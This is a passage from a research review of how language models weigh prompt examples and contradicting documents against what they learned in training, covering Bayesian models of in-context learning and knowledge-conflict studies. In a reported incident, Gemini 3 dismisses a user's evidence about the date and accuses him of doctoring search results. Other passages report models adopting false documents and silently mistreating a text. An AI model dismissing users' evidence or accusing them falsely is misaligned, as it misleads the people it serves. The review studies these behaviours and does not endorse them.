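P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task) × P(task | prompt)

The simplest version of the flipped-label test has two candidate tasks, labelling sentiment as usual and labelling it in reverse. The usual task starts with a much higher prior, but each flipped example is more likely under the reversed task and so adds weight to it.

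What a model can learn this way depends on which tasks its prior includes. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on three families of artificial tasks. In one, the model saw colored balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next color. They compared its predictions with those of two ideal Bayesian reasoners. The memorizing reasoner assumes that the urn is one of those used in training, while the generalizing reasoner allows for any mixture of colors. Suppose training used only two urns, one 20 percent red and one 80 percent red, and a new urn yields 60 red balls in 100 draws. The memorizing reasoner concludes that this is the second urn and gives red an 80 percent chance on the next draw, while the generalizing reasoner gives it about 60 percent.

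Transformers trained on few urns behaved like the memorizing reasoner, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. With an intermediate number of urns, models generalized at first and memorized later, much like the fading of in-context learning that Chan and colleagues saw. A formula with three adjustable numbers predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights.

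The memorizing reasoner updates correctly given a prior that rules out any third urn, even though it seems to ignore the evidence in front of it. Bayes' rule determines how to revise a prior, but it can't show whether the prior was sensible. A language model that keeps using the usual meaning of "negative" when the examples reverse the labels might be giving the examples too little weight, or it might assign reversed labels a very low prior probability.

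### How many examples it takes to overcome a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the Bayesian account into a formula for real language models. It covers two ways of changing a model's behavior. One is to put examples in the prompt. The other is activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal activity to push it toward some behavior. The log-odds that the model adopts the new behavior are

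log-odds = am + b + gN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, which is negative if the behavior is unlikely at first. N is the number of examples and g sets how much they count. The strength of the steering is m, and a is its effect per unit. The probability of the behavior is then 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), so it rises with N. (The published equations are inconsistent about signs. This version is the one in which examples of a behavior make it more likely.)

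If every example added the same weight, the last term would be gN. The exponent 1 − α comes from earlier findings that a model's loss on the nth example shrinks in proportion to 1/n^α. Adding up these losses over N examples gives a total proportional to N^(1−α).

The model is equally likely to show the old and the new behavior when the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(am + b)/g]^(1/(1−α))

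For a model with no steering (m = 0), b = −4, g = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover is 4², or 16 examples. With b = −8 it is 8², or 64, so doubling the prior log-odds quadruples the number of examples needed. With b = −4, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the crossover from 16 examples to 4.

In the 16-example case, the probability of the new behavior is 12 percent after 4 examples, 50 percent after 16 and 88 percent after 36. The first example adds 1 to the log-odds, while the sixteenth adds only 0.13. Bayes' rule gives independent examples equal weight, so if these examples are independent, discounting the later ones counts as prior override. Some discount is reasonable if the examples largely repeat one another. The formula's discount is fitted to the model's behavior, so it doesn't show how large the discount should be. The formula also implies that enough examples will overcome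 any prior if α is below 1, which is relevant to the claim that models never fully learn flipped labels.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five sets of questions about personality and outlook. Each question asked whether the model would make a certain statement, and the examples in the prompt showed the answers that, for instance, a psychopath or a moral nihilist would give. They used up to 128 examples and 29 steering strengths, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sets of examples in each condition. They fitted a, b, g and α to the results at most of the steering strengths and predicted the results at the rest. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five sets, and the correlation for the crossover point was 0.97.

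In another test, the model had to classify sentences from financial news after seeing examples in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings. The correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more examples to adopt the swapped meanings than to adopt a persona. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personality traits the model was already inclined to show.

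These are strong results for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths used for fitting, and the fitting covered every number of examples. The correlations therefore don't show that the formula could predict the effect of 500 examples from the effect of 50. The formula also becomes inaccurate under very strong steering, when the model's answers drift toward chance, and it describes averages, so a single prompt may behave quite differently. Most of the tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, though the correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B.

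A good fit also doesn't show that the model computes Bayes' rule, because other processes, such as copying patterns from earlier in the prompt, can produce an S-shaped curve. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the formula to Llama-3.1-8B as it read sequences of words that traced paths through a hidden network, either a grid or a ring. The model needed more text to pick up the grid, which has more connections, as one would expect from a reasoner with a prior against complicated structures. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, they found signs that it represented the whole structure, but also that it still relied on word pairs it had just seen. They concluded that inference and copying probably operate together.

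### Two equal predictions with different evidence behind them

Bigelow's formula predicts a model's current answer but doesn't test how much that answer would change with more evidence. For example, one head in two coin tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a 50 percent chance of heads. If the next toss is a head, a Bayesian who started with no view about the coin would raise the first estimate to 60 percent and the second to only 51.

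Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models track this difference. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a one-line summary of the number of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how heavily each model's estimate relied on the old evidence relative to the new. For example, if the old evidence counts three times as much as the 16 new tosses, it is worth 48 tosses. For an ideal reasoner, the record and the summary are both worth 64.

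The record was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary 9 to 151, depending on the model and how the researchers asked for the estimate. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. For Qwen3.5-397B, the same summary was worth 9 tosses when the researchers asked how many of the next hundred would be heads and 25 when they asked how likely the next toss was to be heads. The 16 new tosses had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss if they continued the line of the old record instead of starting a new one.

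How documents are grouped can have a similar effect. In Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, software sorted retrieved records into groups and capped each group's contribution. Wrongly splitting a group without changing its content increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging separate groups reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

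Li and colleagues propose that models recompute an estimate from the text each time, without keeping a count of the evidence behind it. Their steering experiments fit this idea, at least for small models. They changed the internal activity of two 8-billion-parameter models once, making them predict heads as often as if they had read a different record of tosses. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 percent of the change remained in one model and 24 percent in the other, while an ordinary record kept over 40 percent of its effect. An irrelevant passage of the same length did not undo the change. Bigelow's formula treats steering as a lasting addition to the log-odds, which holds when the steering stays on throughout. But in the larger Qwen3.8-27B, even the effect of a one-time change lasted about as well as that of an ordinary record.

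Writing out the counts largely solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they noted the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67, whether the model saw the summary or the record, although a model that miscounted used its wrong total. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also treated both the summary and the record as about 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 percent of the weight it gave the record. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, so its result does not show that it could weigh the evidence correctly without writing the counts down.

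## When stored facts beat a contradicting document

Researchers test whether a document can override a stored fact by asking the model the same question twice. They first ask it with no document in the prompt and record the reply as the stored answer. Then they write a passage that supports a different answer, add it to the prompt and ask again. They classify the second reply as the stored answer, the document's answer or something else.

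Many papers summarize the results with the *memorization ratio*:

memorization ratio = stored answers / (stored answers + document's answers)

The memorization ratio leaves out replies that match neither the stored answer nor the document's. Suppose a model gives the stored answer 20 times in 100, the document's answer 40 times and something else 40 times. Its memorization ratio is 20 out of 60, or 33 percent, which suggests that it usually follows the document, but its context-following rate is only 40 percent.

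The contradicting passage is the hardest part of these experiments to get right. Two well-known papers wrote theirs differently and reached opposite conclusions about how often language models keep to stored facts when a passage contradicts them. Both tested models that are now several generations old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons for the disagreement still matter.

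### Swapped names

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used a program to replace every mention of a question's answer in a passage with another answer of the same type. The answers were people, places, organizations, dates or numbers. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage.

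The tests used T5, an early Google language model, fine-tuned to answer questions from retrieved passages. When it was fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model gave the original answer instead of the one swapped into the passage up to 20 percent of the time. With NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the figure was up to 75 percent. Even the model fine-tuned on Natural Questions rarely gave the swapped-in answer in more than half of cases, so many of its replies matched neither answer. For example, when a passage was altered to say that "El Pollo Loco", Spanish for "the crazy chicken", means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

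On Natural Questions, much of the model's tendency to give a memorized answer despite a contradicting document seems to have come from answers it learned during fine-tuning. The memorization ratio was about 30 percent on questions from its training set. On new questions, it was 27 percent if the correct answer had also been the answer to a training question, and 1.5 percent if it had not.

Larger versions of T5 more often answered from memory when the document contradicted it. On familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15 percent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent at 11 billion. Poor retrieval during fine-tuning also raised the ratio. If the training passages often lack the answer, a model does better by relying on memory, and it may keep doing so when a later passage does contain the answer.

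### Fluent counter-evidence

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a passage leaves clues to the original answer. In one of their examples, the altered passage calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT was instructed to answer from the passage, but when asked for the capital, it answered Washington D.C.

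The researchers therefore had language models write the passages from scratch. They first asked each model a question and had it explain its answer, which produced a passage supporting the stored answer. They then picked a rival answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. For example, ChatGPT wrote that the capital of the Kingdom of France was Néma instead of Paris, cited the French government's official website and mentioned a royal palace.

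The researchers then used a separate model to confirm that each passage supported its answer. They also showed each model its own explanation as evidence and dropped the question if the model changed its answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works with Wikipedia pages, this happened 2 to 17 percent of the time, depending on the model. On the remaining questions, the model's stored answer was fairly firm.

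A model's firm answers can be wrong. The eight models answered at most 51 percent of the PopQA questions correctly from memory, and Xie and colleagues kept the wrong answers in the test. One model named Martin Ransohoff as producer of the film *The Cardinal*. The passage written to contradict it named the actual producer, Otto Preminger, so the right response was to give up the stored answer.

The models mostly kept their stored answers when names were swapped, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, but mostly gave them up when shown the generated passages. When the prompt contained two generated passages and no evidence for the stored answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA ranged from 1.7 percent for Vicuna-7B to 15.8 percent for PaLM2. The ratio also varied with the type of question, and Vicuna-7B's was 45 percent on StrategyQA, which has true-or-false questions that require several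 facts.

### What coherence explains

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, and Jeripity Venkata reconciles their results with Longpre's in the same way. The best evidence for this explanation comes from Xie and colleagues' tests of both kinds of passage on the same models. Comparing their results directly with Longpre's would provide much weaker evidence, since a T5 model fine-tuned on one set of questions differs from GPT-4 in many ways besides the passages it is given.

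In Longpre's study, people judged the replacement grammatical in 84 percent of swapped passages, against 98 percent for the originals. But the rest of a swapped passage still points to the original answer. A reader who notices this has good reason to distrust the text, because a sentence that puts the Washington Monument in London is more likely to be a botched edit than a sign that London is the American capital. Bayes' rule gives such evidence little weight, so a model that keeps its stored answer isn't clearly letting its prior override the evidence. In Xie's tests, the larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models kept their answers more often than the smaller ones when names had been swapped, perhaps because they were better at detecting the mismatch.

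But the generated passages differ from the swapped ones in more than coherence. The passage about Néma also cites an authority, adds supporting details and repeats the false name. Any of these could have made it more persuasive.

Xie and colleagues also gave models one passage supporting the stored answer and one contradicting it. The memorization ratio on PopQA then rose to between 43 and 65 percent, which they describe as confirmation bias. Bayes' rule suggests instead that the models kept their stored answers too rarely. Two equally strong passages for opposite answers cancel out and leave the prior, so a model with a firm stored answer should give it nearly every time. The models' sensitivity to passage order is harder to defend under any interpretation. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33 percent when the supporting passage came first and 83 percent when it came second.

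### How wrong the document is

If a test contains only false documents, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring them all. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) also includes correct documents, and varies the size of the errors in the false ones. Its nearly 1,300 questions cover six domains: drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places.

For doses, records and news, they multiplied the true number by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They shifted dates by up to a century in 20-year steps. They distorted names and places to three degrees, so Bob Green could become the similar Rob Greene, the made-up Bilgorn Grevalle or the absurd Blob Lawnface.

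The table gives results for cases in which only one source was right. That source was the model's own answer in the first three columns of figures and the document in the last column.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Took the document's wrong answer | Gave another answer | Took the document's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
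| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

All six models, which date from 2024 or earlier, were much better at accepting correct documents than at rejecting incorrect ones. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but Opus adopted errors about half as often as GPT-4o. A model can therefore reject more incorrect documents without accepting fewer correct ones.

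The further the document's answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it. Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence in the three models that provide probabilities, using the average probability of the words in the answer the model gave without a document. For each increase of 10 percentage points in this probability, the adoption rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the domain. The effect was larger for dates than for news.

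The effects of confidence and distance both go in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. In the case of distance, a drug dose ten times the usual one is more likely to be a misprint than a dose that is 20 percent too high. It is unclear whether the effects are the right size, because the prompts did not tell the models how often the documents were wrong. The pattern also means that models give the least protection against plausible errors, which human readers are also likely to miss.

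Wu and colleagues had each model answer once with the document and once without, then kept the answer to which the model gave the higher probability. This raised accuracy only modestly, because a model that can copy from a document is nearly always confident. It worked better to rank each answer's probability among those of other answers produced the same way, with or without a document, and keep the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the two situations in the table, rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. It adopted wrong answers from documents about a third as often as before, but it rejected correct ones about four times as often.

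### One false sentence about a capital

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used a single sentence as the document, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and followed it with a question about Poland's capital. They paired almost every country with every other country's capital, producing nearly 63,000 prompts, and tested GPT-2 and the Pythia models on them. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appeared in it.

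The models gave the capital they had memorized more often for countries that appeared more often in the training text. Larger models also gave it more often, up to the largest tested, at 2.8 billion parameters. As model size increased, models began to favor the memorized answer first for the most frequently mentioned countries, then for rarer ones.

Models were also less likely to accept a common false city, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Longpre and colleagues had found the reverse when they swapped people's names, with T5 more readily adopting the names of more popular people. One possible reason is that the learned fact that Beijing is China's capital conflicts with the claim that it is Poland's, whereas a famous person can still be the answer to another question.

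*Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026) repeated this test on 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Only some of the models had gone through post-training. Besides capitals, the paper covered official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' founders and headquarters.

Larger models again tended to keep the stored answer more often. Across all models and kinds of fact, the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of stored answers was 0.53, where 1 would mean that the share rose with every increase in size and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. There were large exceptions. Pythia-2.8B gave the stored capital in about 64 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for Pythia-6.9B and 44 percent for Pythia-12B. The post-trained Qwen3-8B gave it in 29 percent of cases, and Qwen3-14B in only 1 percent.

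### When there is no stored fact to keep

A model that never gives its stored answer may trust the document completely, or it may have no stored answer to give. Roughly,

share of stored answers = share of facts the model can recall × share of those it keeps

Suppose one model recalls 10 percent of the facts and keeps half of those answers when a document contradicts them, while another recalls all of the facts and keeps one answer in twenty. Both give the stored answer 5 percent of the time, but the first is ten times as likely to keep an answer it recalls.

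The 31-model study also tested the models on each fact with no false claim in the prompt, to check whether they knew it. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters never produced the right author of a book, so their near-zero share of correct authors in the conflict test is no evidence that they defer to documents. These small models still tended to give the right answer a higher probability than a random wrong one, which suggests that they had stored an association too weak to produce the name.

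Larger models also recall more facts, which makes the effect of size harder to interpret. Across the six kinds of fact, recall rose from 13 percent in the smallest Pythia model to 53 percent in the largest, and from 28 to 64 percent in the Qwen3 models without post-training. Capitals and official languages allow the fairest comparison, because every model with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall 85 percent or more of them. The correlation with size was weakest for these two, at 0.48 and 0.43, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the other four. Some of the overall correlation probably arises because larger models can recall more facts, rather than because they are more likely to give a fact they can recall when a document contradicts it.

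### Where the effect of frequency disappears

Of the 31 models, 17 gave the stored capital clearly more often for countries with common names. Pythia-12B gave it 11 percent of the time for the tenth of countries with the rarest names and 75 percent of the time for the tenth with the most common names. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, name frequency made almost no difference.

*Memory vs. Context?* offers two possible explanations. First, Qwen3's developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, and with that much text a model may learn even rare facts well. Second, the frequency estimates may be inaccurate for Qwen3. Its training text is not public, so the researchers estimated frequency from a general collection of web pages, Wikipedia and news, which may not match Qwen3's training text.

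A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the stored capital in no more than 2.4 percent of cases for any group of countries, which leaves little room for frequency to matter. But this can't explain the version without post-training, which kept the stored capital 21 to 32 percent of the time and still showed no increase for common countries. So the effect seems to fade in some well-trained models, though not in all large ones. In the 14-billion-parameter Ministral-3 model without post-training, the rate rose from 32 percent for the rarest countries to 81 percent for the most common.

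### Post-training can push either way

On average over the six kinds of fact, post-training reduced the share of stored answers in Qwen3 by 13 percentage points. In Ministral-3, it raised the share by 21 points in the Instruct versions and reduced it by 5 in the Reasoning versions. For capitals alone, the share rose by 41 points in the Instruct versions and fell by 14 in the Reasoning versions. Mistral makes both versions from the same base models, so the direction of the change must depend on the kind of post-training as well as on the model family.

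Even these averages combine widely different results. For questions about book authors, post-training lowered the share of stored answers by 60 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 7 in Qwen3-14B.

The researchers gave every model plain text to continue, without the chat formatting that post-trained models normally receive, and limited answers to ten tokens. This setup kept the prompts identical across models, but it also prevented the Reasoning versions from reasoning before they answered, so they may behave differently as assistants.

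### Longer passages and repeated claims

Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the document more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Qwen3-8B without post-training rose from 39 to 97 percent, while GPT-2 medium, which already followed the false sentence 94 percent of the time, gained only 1 point. With the longer passage, nearly every model followed the document at least 90 percent of the time. The main exceptions were the three Instruct versions of Ministral-3, which reached only 71 to 76 percent.

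This supports Xie's finding on a much wider range of models, but other results from the same study suggest that coherence is only part of the explanation. When the researchers put 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the share of false capitals in Pythia-2.8B rose from 29 to 93 percent. The effect did not carry over to other model families. The same text lowered the share by 28 points in the post-trained Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model.

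Repetition was more dependable, at least in Pythia, the only model family in which the researchers tested it. When the false sentence appeared twice, every size of Pythia favored the false capital in 85 to 97 percent of cases. A second copy adds no independent evidence, so it should hardly change the answer. Generated passages tend to repeat the false name, which may explain some of their success.

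In another variation, the sentence became "The capital of Poland is *not* London". The smallest Pythia model still favored London over Warsaw 97 percent of the time, so it seems to have favored whichever city the prompt mentioned. Pythia-12B's preference for the city in the prompt fell from 51 to 9 percent, as it should. A small model's high context-following rate may therefore reflect copying rather than reliance on the document's claims.

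### How the question is worded

The researchers also kept the false sentence fixed and changed the wording that followed it. Qwen3-14B favored the stored capital 0 percent of the time after the standard question, but 95 percent of the time when the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the same words for another country). Without "Of course", it favored the stored capital 71 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B went from 2 percent with the standard question to 95 percent with the "Of course" wording.

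The difference between the most and least favorable of five wordings was 7 to 16 points in GPT-2. It grew with size in Pythia, from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest, and was also large in Qwen3 and Ministral-3. Perhaps a sentence followed by a question and a space for the answer looks like a reading exercise, where the answer should come from the text, while "Of course" introduces common knowledge. If so, the wording works as an implicit instruction about which source to use.

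A single wording can't show how strongly a model favors its stored facts over a contradicting document. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B seems to give its stored capitals no weight, but with "Of course" it seems to keep them almost regardless of the document. The same study's rankings of models by size and family mostly come from one wording, so they could change with another.

### Newer commercial models

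In Jeripity Venkata's tests of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted false sentences even about well-known subjects. Four of the models followed the supplied text 97 to 100 percent of the time for subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, and 94 to 99 percent of the time for those with the most. Only Meta's Llama 4 Maverick followed it clearly less often on popular subjects, dropping from 95 to 72 percent.

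These results fit the idea that models reject passages containing clues that something is wrong, because a single sentence is too short to include such clues. The choice of facts may also have affected the results. The questions came from PopQA and mostly concerned films, books and other creative works. A wrong director for a film is easier to believe than a wrong capital for France, so the same models might comply less often when the facts are harder to doubt. The models' developers have since released newer versions.

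A recent model also rejected a large amount of good evidence. On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date, but it insisted that the year was 2024. He showed it news articles, images and descriptions of events from 2025, which it dismissed as fabrications, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It also accused him of using doctored search results, according to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*, which cites TechCrunch.

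Gemini 3's training data ended in 2024, and at first it had no internet access. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that once the model could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologized. The search results it had rejected were therefore ones a user showed it, not ones it had found itself. These accounts all come from one person's description of one conversation, so they can't show how common the behavior is.

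Bayes' rule may explain why so much evidence had so little effect. Articles about 2025 are far more likely to exist in 2025 than in 2024, unless somebody is making them up to test the model. If the model already assigns a high probability to such a trick, the articles are about equally likely in either year, so adding more of them barely changes its estimate of the year. Results from its own search are harder to dismiss as a user's trick, which may be why they worked.

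The prior was also poor. People nearly always use a model after its training data ends, often a year or more later, so the last year in that data should not be its best guess for the current year.

Karpathy's conversation may not have been an isolated case. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model had to treat the text as fiction set in 2025. It still edited the text, so a user who read only the result might not have noticed the mistake.

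A model may give an outdated answer about a recent event because it never searched for a document, rather than because it rejected one. After the US attack on Caracas in January 2026, chatbots sometimes gave outdated answers. But when the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT about the attack two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*. The Tow Center concluded that the underlying problem was that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search.

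## How the task and an earlier answer change which source wins

A model can follow a document in one conversation and reject it in another, even when the document and the stored fact are the same. Jeripity Venkata argues that studies of knowledge conflict seem to disagree partly because they mix three situations, or "regimes", in which the answer depends on different factors. When a model is given only a document and a question, the document's quality should matter most. When the model has already given its own answer, the outcome should depend on how well it knows the fact. When the prompt includes an instruction about which source to use, that instruction should determine which source the model follows.

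Jeripity Venkata tested this with 450 questions, five models and 9,970 requests. Each model first answered every question with no document, then received a false one-sentence claim in several kinds of prompt, shown here with the running example.

| Situation | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Sentence alone | "The capital of Australia is Sydney", then the question |
| Reported answer | "You said 'Canberra'. Now:", then the same sentence and question |
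| Earlier answer | The question and the model's own reply, "Canberra", as an earlier exchange, then a new message that opens with "New source disagrees" and repeats the sentence and question |
| Document only | An instruction to answer based only on the document, then the sentence and question |
| Own knowledge | An instruction to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document may contain errors, then the sentence and question |

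The next table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the false answer. The last two columns cover 100 of the questions.

| Model | Sentence alone | Reported answer | Earlier answer | Document only | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
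| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

### What changed after an earlier answer

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each followed the false sentence about 14 percentage points less often when the conversation already contained their own answer. Gemini hardly changed. DeepSeek V3's rate of following the false sentence fell the most, but it gave neither the false answer nor its own in 25.5 percent of cases, and it kept its own answer only about a fifth of the time.

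Models followed the false sentence less often when the question was about a well-known subject. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia views. After an earlier answer, Claude followed the false sentence 95.3 percent of the time for the least-viewed subjects and 71.7 percent for the most-viewed. Llama's rate fell from 84.6 to 53.8 percent, and Gemini's only from 96.0 to 94.5. Across the five models, each 2.7-fold increase in page views lowered the odds of following the sentence by 31 to 40 percent.

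Page views are only a rough measure of whether a model can answer a question correctly. With no document, the models answered 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so many of their earlier answers were wrong. The popularity analysis did not control for whether the earlier answer was correct. In the reported-answer prompt, Llama followed the false sentence 83.0 percent of the time when its earlier answer was wrong and 56.6 percent when that answer was right. The other four models showed no clear difference.

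The false answers also varied in plausibility because a program drew them at random from answers to the same type of question. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A model can reject that without a firm memory of the real answer. Absurd claims may also be easier to spot when the subject is famous, which would exaggerate the effect of popularity. Jeripity Venkata checked this by removing all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the sentence alone, and the effect of popularity on Llama roughly halved. This was a harsh test because it also removed questions that Llama got right through firm knowledge.

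### Whether the earlier answer was the cause

Besides the earlier answer, the earlier-answer prompt contains the words "new source disagrees", which the reported-answer prompt does not. Claude and GPT-5.5 may have kept their answers because they had already given them, or because the mention of a disagreement made them more cautious about the new source.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing a model its earlier answer affects how often it changes that answer. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other one. They sometimes left Gemma's first answer visible and sometimes replaced it with "xx". Gemma switched 85.0 percent of the time when its answer was hidden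 and 39.2 percent when it was visible. The advice was the same in both cases, so the visible answer must have made the difference.

In an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, researchers replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answer, so it was not simply copying what it appeared to have said earlier. Ownership also mattered, since Gemma switched about as often when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model as when the answer was hidden.

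In older models, including the stored answer in the prompt can make the model more likely to keep it. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave models documents that corrected their wrong answers. The models kept those answers in at most 6.2 percent of cases. The researchers then added the model's wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On one set of questions, this raised the rate at which Llama2-7B kept its answer from 0.4 to 12.0 percent. They did not test a different wrong answer, so an unrelated name might have distracted the model just as much.

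A model's earlier answer comes from stored knowledge it still has, so seeing that answer again should not make it more confident. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, however, seeing it did make Gemma more confident, which counteracted the model's tendency to overreact to contrary advice. When its answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after contrary advice about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule required, and ended 30 percentage points too low on average. When its answer was visible, it ended 9 points too high. The same two tendencies could counteract each other when a user challenges a correct answer.

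### What instructions did

All five models gave the false answer when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, the three closed commercial models rarely gave it, but Llama and DeepSeek still did more than half the time.

However, the published rates for these two instructions appear to leave out replies that gave neither the false answer nor the model's stored one. Gemini's results for the three popularity groups amount to 6 false answers in 100 questions, but its overall rate of 11.8 percent matches 6 out of 51. If so, nearly half of its replies gave neither answer. The instruction usually stopped Gemini from repeating the false sentence, but it restored the stored answer much less often than the published rate suggests.

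Jeripity Venkata concludes that instructions had the largest effect in the study. This is true of four models but doubtful for DeepSeek. If all replies count, DeepSeek gave the false answer 63 percent of the time under the own-knowledge instruction and 53 percent after an earlier answer.

Another test found a smaller effect. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B kept a correct answer when a user or document asserted a wrong one. Telling the model to rely only on its own knowledge raised the rate from 45 to 57 percent, and telling it to rely only on the user lowered it to 33 percent.

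### How much of the framework survives

Three of Jeripity Venkata's findings hold up reasonably well. Instructions can reverse which source a model follows, familiar facts are harder to override, and some models' answers are harder to change once given. The evidence for the third would be weak without Kumaran's experiment, because of the announcement in the prompt.

The evidence for three distinct regimes is weaker. Document quality is supposed to matter most when the model sees only a document, but Jeripity Venkata never varied it, so that part of the framework rests on the contrast between Longpre's swapped names and Xie's fluent passages. Popularity is supposed to matter mainly after an earlier answer, but it also mattered under the own-knowledge instruction, where Llama's rate fell from 55.9 percent for obscure subjects to 27.3 percent for popular ones.

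Popularity may have mattered just as much when Claude saw the sentence alone, but rates near 100 percent left little room for the difference to show. After an earlier answer, Claude's rates of following the sentence were 95.3 percent for obscure subjects and 71.7 percent for popular ones, a difference of about 2.1 in log-odds. With the sentence alone, the same difference would lower a rate of 99.8 percent for obscure subjects to only 98.4 percent for popular ones. Claude's actual rates were 100 and 98.7 percent. The results therefore also fit a simpler account, without separate regimes, in which popularity, an earlier answer and an instruction each shift the log-odds of following the sentence.

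The study was also done by one independent researcher, and it contains at least one slip. Its discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate after an earlier answer as 94.6 percent for popular subjects, but its results give 94.6 percent for obscure subjects and 71.0 percent for popular ones. Every claim was a single sentence, so the effects may differ in size in a search system that retrieves whole pages.

### The same facts in four tasks

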